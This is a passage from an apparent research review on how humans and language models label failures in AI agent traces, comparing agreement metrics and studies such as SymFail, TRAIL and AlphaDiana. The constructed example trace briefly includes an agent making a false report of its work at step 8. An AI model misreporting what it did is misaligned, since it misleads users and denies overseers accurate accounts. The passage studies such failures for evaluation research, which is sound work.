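MASI penalizes a swapped label more than a missing one. Suppose a Reader D marks missing verification and premature termination. Readers A and D have a Jaccard similarity of 0.33, the same as Readers B and C, but A and D's MASI similarity is 0.11 because each marked a label that the other didn't. The lower score makes sense if the swapped labels refer to different events, but if they are two names for one event, Readers A and D may understand the run the same way, and MASI would exaggerate their disagreement.

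Neither Jaccard similarity nor MASI corrects for chance. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) explains that researchers can report MASI directly or use it as the distance in a coefficient that corrects for chance, such as Krippendorff's alpha. *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025), which describes recordings that can each have several emotion labels, uses 1 minus MASI as the distance in alpha.

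The choice of distance affects the result. Suppose two annotators label four traces:

| Trace | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repetition, verification | Repetition, verification, termination |
| 2 | Verification | Verification |
| 3 | Repetition | Repetition |
| 4 | Repetition, verification | Verification |

Alpha is 0.39 if any difference between two sets counts as complete disagreement. It is 0.52 with the MASI distance, 0.61 with the Jaccard distance, and 0.59 with the Hamming distance, which counts the categories on which two annotators differ. Unused categories raised the percentages above, but they do not raise the Hamming alpha because they affect neither observed nor expected disagreement.

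These alphas all come from the same labels, so no single threshold for "good" agreement can suit all of them. *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (2022) reaches the same conclusion from experiments on various tasks. A paper that reports alpha for sets of labels should name the distance it used, and the team should choose that distance before seeing the results.

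### SymFail's three independent annotators

SymFail is the most detailed evidence on how people label several failures in one trace. Luan and colleagues ran three multi-agent systems on the same 200 web tasks and kept the 536 runs that failed. They derived four categories from MAST:

- **Task-constraint violation** corresponds to MAST's "disobey task specification".
- **Repeated or stalled progress** combines step repetition with failure to recognize when to stop.
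- **Unresolved runtime condition** combines failure to ask for clarification with task derailment, and also covers problems such as a failed tool that the agent never dealt with.
- **Plan-action-outcome inconsistency** corresponds to MAST's "reasoning-action mismatch".

All four annotators first practiced on examples with reference labels. The table shows agreement among the three who labeled every run independently, before the fourth annotator's review.

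| Decision | Fleiss' kappa (95% interval) | All three agree |
|---|---|---|
| Task-constraint violation present | 0.696 (0.617–0.769) | 90.9% |
| Repeated or stalled progress present | 0.374 (0.306–0.440) | 68.8% |
| Unresolved runtime condition present | 0.718 (0.671–0.764) | 79.3% |
| Plan-action-outcome inconsistency present | 0.688 (0.628–0.745) | 82.6% |
| Exact set of categories | 0.574 (0.535–0.612) | 52.2% |
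| Primary category | 0.622 (0.545–0.692) | 85.6% |
| Kind of step where the failure began | 0.811 (0.759–0.857) | 91.0% |
| Exact step where the failure began | Not defined | 73.9% |
| Complete annotation | Not reported | 39.2% |

The annotators agreed fairly well on most individual decisions, but all three gave the same complete annotation in only 210 of the 536 runs, because a disagreement on any part rules out an exact match. In 256 of the other 326 runs, the three did not all choose the same set of categories. In the remaining 70, they chose the same set but differed on the primary category or the location.

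Exact-set kappa is a harsh measure for this task because it treats two annotators who share three categories and differ on the fourth as disagreeing completely. Luan and colleagues do not report an alpha with partial credit, although anyone could calculate one from their released labels.

Annotators agreed least on repetition. The upper end of its interval, 0.440, is well below the lower end for each of the other three categories, so sampling error does not explain the gap. Uneven prevalence does not explain it either. The agreement figures imply that the three annotators marked repetition in about 21% of runs on average and task-constraint violation in about 89%. Task-constraint violation is therefore even more unevenly split than repetition, yet its kappa is 0.696.

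### What the fourth annotator changed

The fourth annotator could revise anything and did not have to follow the majority.

| Three initial annotations | Runs | What the fourth annotator did |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 210 | Kept the shared annotation in 187, changed it in 23 |
| Two the same | 214 | Kept the majority's in 124, kept the minority's in 48, wrote a new one in 42 |
| All different | 112 | Kept one of the three in 77, wrote a new one in 35 |

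When two of three annotators agreed, the fourth sided with them only 58% of the time. In 112 runs, no complete annotation had a majority.

Most of the changes to categories were additions. The fourth annotator added 123 labels that none of the other three had assigned and removed 69 that at least one of them had. In 423 of the 536 runs, the final set was every category that anyone had marked. This suggests that, in the fourth annotator's judgment, the other three mainly missed failures and seldom marked ones that were not there. Task-constraint violation was an exception, because the 69 removals include the 16 unanimous labels mentioned earlier.

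Repetition accounted for 86 of the fourth annotator's 123 additions. SymFail's final labels include it in 288 runs, or 54%, whereas the other annotators had marked it in about 21% of runs on average. Majority voting would have put the share at no more than 19%, because the published figures imply that at least two of those annotators marked repetition in at most 101 runs.

Majority voting works badly here because it discards any failure that only one annotator noticed. Suppose three annotators each find a real failure with probability p, independently of one another, and never mark a false one. Majority voting then keeps a real failure with probability 3p² − 2p³, while keeping everything that at least one annotator marked raises this to 1 − (1 − p)³.

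| Share each annotator finds | Found by majority vote | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% |
| 40% | 35% | 78% |

Majority voting helps only if each annotator finds more than half of the cases. If SymFail's final labels are right, its three annotators found at most 39% of the repetition cases on average. Accepting every label that any annotator proposes misses fewer cases but keeps every false label.

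The final labels may not be right, though, because one person decided them after seeing the other annotations. Luan and colleagues leave independent re-annotation to future work. The increase in repetition labels is also odd. The written rule excludes a single justified retry, so applying it should remove labels, but the fourth annotator mostly added them.

The three annotators may have overlooked a great deal of repetition, or the fourth may have had a broader idea of "stalled progress". Luan and colleagues cite the disagreement over this category as a reason for the rule, so the three may also have worked without its final wording. In that case, 0.374 would not measure how consistently people apply the final rule. A second reviewer who labeled the same runs without seeing the fourth annotator's decisions could help distinguish these explanations.

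### Recording every failure or only the main one

Researchers can reduce disagreement by changing what annotators have to record, but each change gives up some information. Marking every category that applies preserves the most information, but it also gives annotators the most chances to miss something and does not show which failure mattered most.

A primary label makes the task simpler. In SymFail, pairs of annotators agreed on the primary category 90% of the time but on the exact set of categories only 65%. However, SymFail's final labels show that primary labels are a poor basis for counting failures.

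| Category | Present | Primary |
|---|---|---|
| Task-constraint violation | 439 (82%) | 125 (23%) |
| Repeated or stalled progress | 288 (54%) | 69 (13%) |
| Unresolved runtime condition | 289 (54%) | 203 (38%) |
| Plan-action-outcome inconsistency | 466 (87%) | 139 (26%) |

Unresolved runtime conditions are by far the most common primary category but only the third most common failure when all labels are counted. A developer who saw only the primary labels would think that agents violated task constraints in fewer than a quarter of runs, but the complete label sets include violations in more than four fifths. Luan and colleagues use the complete sets to describe how common each failure is.

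The agreement figure for the primary category also needs checking. Pairwise agreement of 89.9% and a kappa of 0.622 imply an expected agreement of about 73%. With four categories, that is possible only if a single category received about 85% of the three annotators' labels, but in the final labels no category is primary in more than 38% of runs.

The fourth annotator's changes cannot explain the difference. According to the counts of kept and changed annotations, the final annotations match 934 of the 1,608 initial ones. If the three annotators and the fourth had used the primary categories at such different rates, at most about 870 could match. At least one of the published figures must be wrong, so the kappa of 0.622 is uncertain until someone recalculates it from the released labels.

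### Choosing the earliest responsible point

A rule for locating failures can settle disputes over causal chains. Luan and colleagues place the failure at the earliest error that someone could act on, so later repetitions do not move it. Under their guide, a failure begins at the tool call if the call was unjustified, or at the result if the call was reasonable but the agent did not deal with what it returned.

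This rule would have made TRAIL's labels for the page-scrolling tool consistent, because the agent's malformed call is always the earliest error. It helps less with the constructed trace, because the first retry may be justified. The failure could then begin at step 5, with the second error message, which the agent did not deal with, or at step 6, with the next identical call.

All three SymFail annotators chose the same step in 74% of runs, and at least two did in 96%. These figures are encouraging, but many of the steps may have been easy to agree on because most failures began very early. When Luan and colleagues later replayed the runs up to the point of failure, 71% had only two or three steps to replay. Annotators who always looked near the start would often have agreed by chance.

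The rule also leaves later failures unrecorded. If annotators record only the earliest point in the constructed trace, they will miss the false report at step 8, which is arguably the failure that matters most to the user. They can avoid this by labeling every failure and using the earliest point only to choose where to attempt a repair.

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* has a similar rule for stages of the workflow. Annotators choose the stage where the evidence shows that the fault entered or, if the evidence doesn't show this, the stage where the fault first became visible. A wrong answer caused by misunderstanding the goal belongs to the goal-interpretation stage. If the agent did everything else correctly but summarized its work wrongly, the failure belongs to the final stage.

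Annotators can still disagree because they first have to decide whether the evidence shows where the fault began. An annotator who thinks it does will choose an earlier stage than one who thinks it does not.

### Splitting a trace into single-failure episodes

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen) avoids sets of labels by using the single-failure episodes described earlier. Of the 467 GitHub reports and code changes, 301 produced more than one episode. Each episode had exactly one source, stage, capability and type, so ordinary kappa could measure agreement on each of the four.

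The table gives all four labels for the three versions of their failed tool call, which look alike to the user.

| What happened | Source | Type | Stage | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent invented an incorrect argument | Agent | Tool misuse | Execution | Acting |
| The request was valid but the API was unavailable | External | API or tool failure | Execution | Acting |
| The API returned a malformed response and the agent did not check it | Mixed | Depends on the evidence | Execution | Acting |

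Two annotators who disagree completely about the cause will still agree on the stage and the capability. Reporting only those two labels would overstate their agreement. Source and type labels are harder to agree on, but they separate failures that need different repairs.

Some evidence suggests that the distinction is useful. Li, Bahsoon and Chen found a visible fix in 17 GitHub episodes. Developers fixed all ten of the external failures outside the agent. They fixed four of the seven agent failures in the agent itself and the other three through configuration, framework or documentation changes. Seventeen cases are too few for a general conclusion.

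Applied to the constructed trace, this method would produce at least three episodes:

1. The API rejects the first request at steps 2 and 3. The source depends on whether the request was malformed or the order system was down, which the trace does not show.
2. The agent repeats the call without using the error message, at steps 4 to 7. Li, Bahsoon and Chen classify this kind of behavior as a failure of self-regulation by the agent.
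3. The agent makes a false report at step 8, which belongs to the final stage.

Readers A and B would no longer have to argue about which failure was primary. They could also agree on the second and third episodes without settling what caused the first.

Splitting the trace into episodes then becomes the difficult step, and the kappas for finished episodes do not measure agreement on it. One annotator might treat the two retries as a single episode and another as two. Li, Bahsoon and Chen acknowledge that splitting remains a matter of interpretation and that one failure can involve several stages or capabilities.

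Splitting a trace into episodes also removes the connections between failures. A list of three episodes does not show that the first led to the other two, so a developer might fix all three when fixing the first would have been enough. Episodes from the same run are not independent evidence either. Li, Bahsoon and Chen partly account for this dependence by resampling whole code repositories when they calculate confidence intervals for their main comparisons.

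### Keeping the disagreement

Some disagreements may have no single correct answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports substantial disagreement among human experts about which step caused a failure. It argues that many failures have several plausible explanations and that a benchmark should accept more than one. The constructed trace supports this view, since careful readers can agree on the events and still defend different starting points.

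The paper's other evidence is weaker. When asked for several explanations of the same failure, a language model gave answers that varied in a way that resembled the experts' disagreement. But the researchers used a setting that makes a model's answers more random, so some variation would have occurred even if each failure had one clear cause.

Accepting several answers also makes a benchmark easier. In a 30-step trace, a random guess is right about 3% of the time if only one step is correct, but 10% of the time if the benchmark accepts three different steps chosen by three annotators. Unless someone reviews the evidence for each answer, the benchmark would also treat an annotator's oversight the same as a well-supported interpretation.

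A dataset can include both final labels and a record of the disagreement. Luan and colleagues released the three initial annotations for every run, along with the final one, the reasons and the supporting evidence. Developers can use the final labels, while researchers can test a different voting rule, calculate an alpha with partial credit or check whether annotators disagreed about a failure because some overlooked it or because they interpreted it differently.

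## How closely do language models agree with human annotators?

People label traces too slowly to cover a large collection. Cemri and colleagues wanted labels for 1,642 traces, but their agreement studies covered only 21. They therefore prompted a language model to apply the codebook and tested its labels against human ones. Published kappas between such models and people range from below zero to above 0.8. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the models labeled and how researchers scored them.

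### How a model annotator works

The model annotators in these studies are general-purpose language models with a prompt. The usual procedure is:

1. The researchers write a prompt containing the codebook and, in some studies, a few labeled examples.
2. They add the trace and sometimes further information, such as the correct answer to the agent's task.
3. The model returns the categories it finds, usually with a reason or a piece of evidence for each.
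4. A program checks the format of the response and, in stricter versions, whether the cited evidence exists.

Cemri and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model a trace, the MAST definitions and examples from their human-annotated data. The model returned the failure categories with a short reason for each.

*AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter version to study agents that solve problems with checkable answers. The annotator, GPT-5.6-sol, received the problem, the trace, the reference answer and the grading result. It answered yes or no for each of 17 error categories and had to cite a place in the record for every yes. A wrong final answer did not count as evidence of any particular mistake.

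In the constructed trace about the delivery address, a yes answer for repetition would have to cite the identical calls. A program can confirm that those calls exist, but not whether they amount to a failure, which Readers A and B disagreed about.

### Traces that are too long for the model

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Deshpande and colleagues tested eight models on TRAIL in 2025, and three could not process its software-repair traces. Those traces averaged about 728,000 tokens for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models tested, which had a window of 200,000 tokens. TRAIL's longest trace is too long even for a window of a million tokens.

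Researchers can split a trace into parts for a model to label. When Zhou and colleagues had a model label the function of each step, they split long inputs at step boundaries or switched to a version of the model with a longer context window. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, had their model label one step at a time, with the eight preceding steps as context.

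Splitting a trace can hide failures that develop over several steps. Suppose one model call receives steps 1 to 4 of the constructed trace and another receives steps 5 to 8. The first part contains a call and a single retry, which Luan and colleagues' rule allows. The second part contains only one of these calls, so it shows no repetition. Neither part would get the label, although the full trace has three identical calls.

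Another option is to shorten the trace before labeling it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied debates in which several agents answer a question and then revise their answers after reading one another's. A model condensed each failed debate into a card listing what the agents did, the errors in each round and the supporting evidence. The study's pipeline then assigned categories from the card. This keeps early and late events together, but the pipeline can't categorize an error that the card omits.

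### MAST's annotator in 2025

Cemri and colleagues tested o1 on traces held out from their agreement studies, with and without examples in the prompt.

| | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without examples | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| With examples | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.833 | 0.77 |

Accuracy is the share of yes-or-no decisions on which the model matched the human label. Recall is the share of human marks that the model also made, and precision is the share of the model's marks that match a human one.

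These figures let us reconstruct the four counts behind the kappa. Let h be the share of decisions people marked as failures. With examples, the model found 0.77h and missed 0.23h. A precision of 0.833 means one false mark for every five correct ones, or about 0.154h. The misses and false marks total 0.384h, which must equal the 6% of decisions the model got wrong, so h is about 0.156. The same steps give the counts without examples.

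| Per 1,000 decisions | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark the category | 102 | 120 |
| Only the human label marks it | 62 | 36 |
| Only the model marks it | 48 | 24 |
| Neither marks it | 788 | 820 |

With examples, people marked 156 decisions and the model marked 144. The counts give:

Po = (120 + 820) / 1,000 = 0.940

Pe = 0.156 × 0.144 + 0.844 × 0.856 ≈ 0.745

κ = (0.940 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.765

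This matches the published 0.77 to within rounding. By the same counts, a program that never marked a failure would be 84% accurate, compared with the model's 94%. At 14 decisions per trace, 1,000 decisions cover about 71 traces, so the model missed about one failure in every two traces and marked about one false failure in every three.

The test was probably very small. All the published figures but one fit a test with only 13 human marks. Without examples, the model would have found eight of them and made four false marks, but that gives a precision of 0.67 instead of the published 0.68. With examples, it would have found ten and made two false marks. The test would have had 84 or 85 decisions in total, from either six traces with 14 categories or five traces with 17. A test two or three times as large with the same proportions would fit equally well.

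If there were 13 marks, the examples helped the model find two more failures and avoid two false marks. The 95% interval for its recall would run from about 50% to 92%. The rise in kappa from 0.58 to 0.77 is therefore weak evidence that examples help in general, and a pooled kappa from so few marks gives almost no information about the rarer categories.

### AlphaDiana's comparison with two people

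In a larger and newer test, Zhou and colleagues sampled 60 failed runs and had two people label them separately with the 17 error categories. They excluded 18 runs, including six in which the agent's answer turned out to be acceptable and nine whose outcome they could not settle. The remaining 42 runs gave 714 yes-or-no decisions for each pair of annotators.

The two people agreed on 86.8% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.472 (95% interval 0.393 to 0.554). The model agreed with them on 88.0% of decisions on average, with a kappa of 0.538 (0.470 to 0.602). The intervals overlap, and Zhou and colleagues call the two levels of agreement comparable.

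The model agreed with one person on 84.5% of decisions and with the other on 91.5%, a large difference that the average doesn't show. The counts below follow from these percentages and the published precision and recall, and they also reproduce both published kappas.

| Pair | Both mark it | Only one marks it | Neither marks it | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 and Person 2 | 57 | 94 | 563 | 0.47 |
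| Model and Person 1 | 50 | 111 | 553 | 0.38 |
| Model and Person 2 | 88 | 61 | 565 | 0.69 |

The model agreed with Person 1 less than Person 2 did. Its average kappa is higher than the kappa between the two people only because it labeled so much like Person 2. One reason may be that the model and Person 2 marked errors more readily, making 120 and 117 marks, while Person 1 made 91. For the same model on the same runs, a researcher who had hired only one person would have reported a kappa of 0.69 with Person 2 or 0.38 with Person 1.

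The model and the people may also have worked from different evidence. Only 347 of the 714 decisions passed a screen for shared evidence. On those, the model agreed with people 86.7% of the time and the two people agreed with each other 85.0% of the time, so the comparison looks much the same as it does for all 714.

### Why closer agreement does not mean greater accuracy

A model can agree with two people more, on average, than they agree with each other and still make more mistakes than either of them. Suppose 100 yes-or-no decisions have known answers. Two people each get 90 right, and their mistakes are unrelated, so they agree on about 82. A model gets 85 right. It makes all ten of Person 2's mistakes and five more, and its mistakes are unrelated to Person 1's. The model then agrees with Person 2 on 95 decisions and with Person 1 on about 78, an average of about 86.5.

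The model agrees with Person 2 on 95 decisions and with Person 1 on about 78. Its average of 86.5 is higher than the 82 decisions on which the two people agree, even though the model is the least accurate of the three. This could happen if the model and Person 2 both applied a definition too broadly, or if an agent's confident explanation misled them both.

A model that made no mistakes would agree with each person on 90 decisions, which is also more than 82. A reader therefore can't tell from the average alone whether a model labels perfectly or copies somebody's errors.

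The model's agreement with each person separately is more informative. If the model and the two people make unrelated mistakes, and both people do better than guessing, a model more accurate than both should agree with each of them more than they agree with each other. The model in *AlphaDiana* passed that threshold with only one person. Its accuracy would then fall between theirs if the assumptions hold, but they may not, and the model fell short with Person 1 by only 17 decisions.

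In Zhou and colleagues' study of step functions, three human annotators classified 60 passages or tool calls as understanding, planning, reasoning, tool use, verification or finalization, without seeing the model's labels. The categories describe functions rather than failures, but the task shows how much the choice of reference matters.

| Comparison | Observed agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
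| Two people, average | 63.2% | 0.470 |
| Model and one person, average | 76.0% | 0.644 |
| Model and the human majority | 90.9% | 0.868 |

A majority vote removes many of the mistakes that only one annotator makes, so a model can agree with the majority more often than with any individual. The 90.9% also excludes the hardest cases, the five of the 60 steps that had no majority. Zhou and colleagues also used this exercise to calibrate their instructions, so agreement may be somewhat lower on new material.

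### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of whether a model could take a person's place on an annotation team. The test requires at least three people who have labeled the same items. The researcher leaves out each person in turn and checks, for each item, whether that person or the model agrees better with the remaining people.

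Suppose three annotators (A, B and C) and a model label the same ten traces for one failure category. All four agree on six traces. C disagrees with the other three on two, A disagrees with the other three on one, and the model disagrees with the other three on one.

The first comparison leaves out C and checks how well C and the model each match A and B. The model does better on the two traces where only C disagreed with the rest, because it matches both A and B while C matches neither. C does better on the trace where only the model disagreed. The trace where only A disagreed is a tie, since C and the model both match B but not A, and the other six traces are also ties. Ties count for both sides, so the model does at least as well as C on nine traces, and C does at least as well as the model on eight.

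| Person left out | Traces where the model does at least as well | Traces where the person does at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 |
| B | 9 | 10 |
| C | 9 | 8 |

The model is level with A, slightly worse than B and slightly better than C. The full test then checks whether results like these could be due to chance. It also allows the model to be slightly worse than a person, because such a model may still be worth using if it costs much less. The model passes if it meets this standard against at least half of the people. Ten traces would be far too few for a firm result.

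*AlphaDiana*'s error labels come from only two people, so the test does not strictly apply, but the model can still be compared with each person using the other's labels as the reference. The two people scored 86.8% against each other. The model scored 91.5% against Person 2's labels, so it would be a good substitute for Person 1. It scored 84.5% against Person 1's labels, so it would be a slightly worse substitute for Person 2. Luan and colleagues' released labels would allow a proper test, since three people independently labeled every run.

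Passing the test would show that the model's labels fit the team's. In the ten-trace example, C loses to the model on two traces because C disagreed with everyone else. If C was the only one who noticed the failure, the model gets credit for missing it. This is a serious limitation for agent failures, because a failure that only one person marks may well be real. The fourth annotator in Luan and colleagues' study usually kept such labels.

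### Fine categories in multi-agent debates

Pitre and colleagues built a codebook with six broad categories and two levels of narrower ones. One broad category, recovery failures, covers debates in which the agents fail to correct a mistake. Its narrower categories include ignoring a correction and failing to resolve a disagreement.

Models that were given whole debates and asked for labels directly produced poor and uneven results, especially for the narrow categories. They sometimes identified broad consensus or recovery failures, but had trouble with labels that required following evidence through the debate, assigning an error to a particular turn, or deciding whether a later reply had repaired an earlier mistake.

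The researchers' own pipeline, which first condenses each debate into a card, performed much better. Three people labeled each of 200 randomly chosen failed debates, and the team then settled their disagreements. Compared with these human labels, the pipeline's micro-F1, which combines precision and recall over all the labels, was 0.91 on the broad categories and 0.84 on the narrow ones.

Pitre and colleagues report human agreement as Jaccard similarity, at 0.82 for broad categories and 0.73 for narrow ones. The pipeline's scores are higher, but they are F1 scores. For two sets of labels with Jaccard similarity J, F1 equals 2J/(1 + J), so the human figures convert to about 0.90 and 0.84. The conversion is approximate for averages, but it suggests that the pipeline matched the settled labels about as well as people matched one another.

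F1 also doesn't correct for chance, and some of the broad categories are extremely common. In the full set of 3,211 failed debates, the automatic labels include a recovery failure in 94.9% and a consensus failure in 83.4%. A program that marked the same five broad categories in every debate would score about 0.77 against those labels. The pipeline's 0.91 is well above that, but it would be more impressive if each category were rare.

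The comparison shows that a pipeline's good result does not carry over to a model that receives the same codebook and an unprepared trace. It doesn't isolate the effect of the cards, because the pipeline also drew on a codebook that the researchers had developed from the same kind of cards, and it assigned categories in several stages.

### One person, one model and 56 steps

Zhao and colleagues studied whether agents built on different models have stable working styles. They used GPT-OSS-120B to label 947,383 steps from 27,803 traces. For each step, the model selected up to three short quotations and assigned each to one of ten groups of behavior, such as planning or executing, and then to a narrower type. The labels describe ordinary behaviors rather than failures, so the study is only indirect evidence about failure labels.

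One person annotated 56 steps from eight traces to check the labels. The kappa between the person and the model was 0.30, pooled over the ten groups. The table shows six of the groups.

| Behavior | Steps the person marked | Steps the model marked | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 11 | 5 | 0.43 |
| Executing | 41 | 34 | 0.25 |
| Planning | 11 | 22 | 0.22 |
| Grounding | 16 | 23 | 0.11 |
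| Memory | 13 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Evaluate | 7 | 9 | −0.16 |

The kappa for "Evaluate" matches the value expected if the person and the model never marked the same step. For "Memory", the model found none of the 13 steps that the person marked. A researcher could not use labels like these to compare how often agents use memory, no matter how many steps the model labeled.

With only eight traces, the individual kappas are imprecise. The check also used only one human annotator, so it cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from the model and how much from categories that may be hard for anyone to apply consistently. In *AlphaDiana*, people classifying steps into just six functions reached a kappa of only 0.47 with one another.

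### What the scores on TRAIL measure

TRAIL asks a model to list every error in a trace, with each error's category and exact span. Deshpande and colleagues reported three main scores. Category F1 measures whether the model found the right kinds of error, location accuracy measures whether it found the right spans, and joint accuracy requires the correct category at the correct span. The table gives the scores on the question-answering traces for three of the models they tested in 2025.

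| Model | Category F1 | Location accuracy | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.389 | 0.546 | 0.183 |
| o3 | 0.296 | 0.535 | 0.092 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.218 | 0.107 | 0.028 |

On the longer software-repair traces, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a joint accuracy of only 0.050, and o3 could not process them.

Joint accuracy is much stricter than MAST's kappa. Suppose the human labels for the constructed trace are resource abuse at step 4 and hallucination at step 8, and a model's labels are resource abuse at step 6 and goal deviation at step 8. The model gets one category and one location right, but not for the same error, so its joint accuracy is zero. With MAST, it would get full credit for finding repetition anywhere in the trace. A kappa of 0.77 on one task and a joint accuracy of 18% on the other can therefore both accurately describe what models could do in 2025.

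TRAIL also scores models as if its published labels were correct. Some of those labels contradict the traces or describe the same behavior twice, so a model loses credit when it avoids these labeling errors.

Madvil and colleagues reported a location accuracy of 86% in May 2026, far above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 24% on the same software-repair traces. But they tested a multi-part evaluator, not a single prompted model, and the two scores may have been calculated differently. Madvil and colleagues define location accuracy as the share of flagged spans that contain a labeled error, which ignores errors the evaluator missed. About 29% of the spans in the benchmark contain errors, so flagging spans at random would score about 29% by that definition. Several of the 2025 models scored far below that, so their scores may have included a penalty for missed errors.

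*Agentic CLEAR* (2026) tested whether a model could discover TRAIL's error categories without receiving the codebook. GPT-5 listed 15 recurring issues, which together covered all 12 of TRAIL's reasoning and planning categories. GPT-OSS-120B listed 12 issues, which covered 10 of the categories. Claude Opus 4.6 matched the issues to the categories, and the researchers verified the matches. The models therefore recognized the general kinds of failure in the collection, but coverage does not measure whether they would assign the categories to the right traces.

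### What makes agreement higher or lower

Agreement with human annotators varies widely between models. In the 2025 TRAIL test, eight models labeled the same question-answering traces, and their category F1 ranged from 0.041 to 0.389. Letting a model reason for longer had a much smaller effect. When Deshpande and colleagues lowered o3's reasoning effort from high to low, its category F1 fell from 0.296 to 0.264. These results can't be used to measure how much better the models of late 2026 are, because the newer studies used different traces and codebooks.

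Agreement is usually higher for broad categories. When Zhao and colleagues scored the same annotations at two levels, micro-F1 was 0.45 for the ten groups and 0.30 for the narrower types. Part of this gap is automatic, since an annotator who gets the narrow type right also gets the group right. Human annotators, such as those in Pitre and colleagues' study, show the same pattern, so a lower score on narrow categories does not by itself show that the model is worse than a person. An average over broad categories can also hide large differences between them. On TRAIL, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 of 0.70 for goal deviation, while nearly every model scored zero on failures to keep track of context.

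Results are mixed on whether requiring models to cite evidence improves their agreement with human annotators. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, the panel of models agreed somewhat more closely with TRAIL's experts when the models had to cite evidence, whether one model's report was enough or three had to agree. But Zhao and colleagues, who also required every quotation to appear word for word in the step, got a kappa of 0.30. A citation rule can stop a model from inventing evidence, but the model can still put a genuine quotation in the wrong category.

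The same panel's results with two different codebooks suggest that the wording of the categories matters too. The wording of the prompt also matters. Pitre and colleagues found communication errors in 34.6% of successful debates but only 18.4% of failed ones, the opposite of what one might expect. They labeled the failed debates with a prompt that assumed a failure and the successful ones with a prompt that did not reveal the outcome. They attribute most of the difference to minor problems that turned up only with the second prompt.

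## Does agreement between models, or with a model's draft, count as independent evidence?

Testing a model's labels against people's requires people to label traces without seeing the model's answers. This takes a lot of time, so researchers often use one of two shortcuts. Some have a second model label the same traces and treat agreement as confirmation. Others give people the model's labels as a draft to correct (pre-annotation). Either shortcut can produce high agreement on wrong labels, because the annotators' mistakes may have a common source.

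### Two models with the same bias

Suppose two models label 100 traces for step repetition, where a single justified retry does not count. Each model labels 80 traces correctly. In the first scenario, their mistakes are unrelated. In the second, the other 20 traces contain only a single justified retry, and both models mislabel them because they count every retry as repetition.

| | Unrelated mistakes | Shared bias |
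|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each model | 80% | 80% |
| Traces on which they agree | 68 | 100 |
| Agreed labels that are right | 64 (94%) | 80 (80%) |

If two models make unrelated mistakes, their agreement is useful evidence, because the labels they share are more accurate than either model's labels alone. A person can then review the 32 traces on which the models disagree. If both models share a bias and label every justified retry as a failure, they agree on every trace, so kappa is 1 and the second model adds nothing. No trace goes to a person, and the researcher reports all the justified retries as failures.

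Models have many opportunities to make the same mistake when they label traces. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent whose command to move into a project folder failed at step 2 without printing anything. The agent then built a website in the wrong folder, and the first error message appeared at step 23. Any model that tends to blame the first visible error would choose step 23, so several such models would agree on the wrong step.

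### How many votes is a panel worth?

Researchers have measured shared errors on other labeling tasks. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models on items with known labels. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), although unrelated errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The paper summarizes this dependence as an effective number of votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

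Here k is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between two models' errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judge which of two answers is better. Ten of these models provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges, even when all ten agreed.

Choosing models from different developers should make their errors less correlated, but not independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar errors when they share a developer or base architecture. Accurate models also make more similar errors, so replacing weak annotators with strong ones may not reduce the similarity. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, two judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39. The average across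 different models was 0.24, which is lower but still well above zero.

None of these measurements used agent traces, where errors could be more strongly or more weakly correlated. If the correlations were the same as for the panels of nine and ten, three models labeling a trace would count as between 1.7 and 2.1 independent votes.

### Three models vote on where a failure began

*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used voting to label 1,496 failed runs from Captain-Agent and Magentic-One. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each read the whole trace and named the step where the failure began.

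| Votes | Runs | Source of the final label |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 766 (51%) | The vote |
| Two of three | 346 (23%) | The vote |
| Remaining runs | 384 (26%) | Manual review |

"Unanimous" here means that all the usable answers agreed, so some of these runs may have had fewer than three votes. If no two models agreed in the 384 remaining runs, pairs of models chose the same step about 59% of the time. Failed runs averaged 26 steps, so guessing would produce far less agreement. The models were responding to something in the traces, but it could have been a conspicuous symptom instead of the cause of the failure.

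*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how often one of these models would match people. It tested Claude Opus 4.6 on Who&When, whose human-labeled logs come from the same two agent systems. After reading a complete log, the model chose the same step as the human annotators in 47% of the Captain-Agent logs and 28% of the Magentic-One logs. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are closely related to the other two voting models, did no better.

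If Opus matched people at those rates on the 714 Captain-Agent and 782 Magentic-One runs that Jin and colleagues labeled, it would match a human label in about 550 runs. But the models were unanimous in 766 runs, and whenever Opus took part in a unanimous vote, the chosen label was also Opus's label. At least 216 of the 766 unanimous labels, or 28%, would therefore differ from the step a human annotator would choose.

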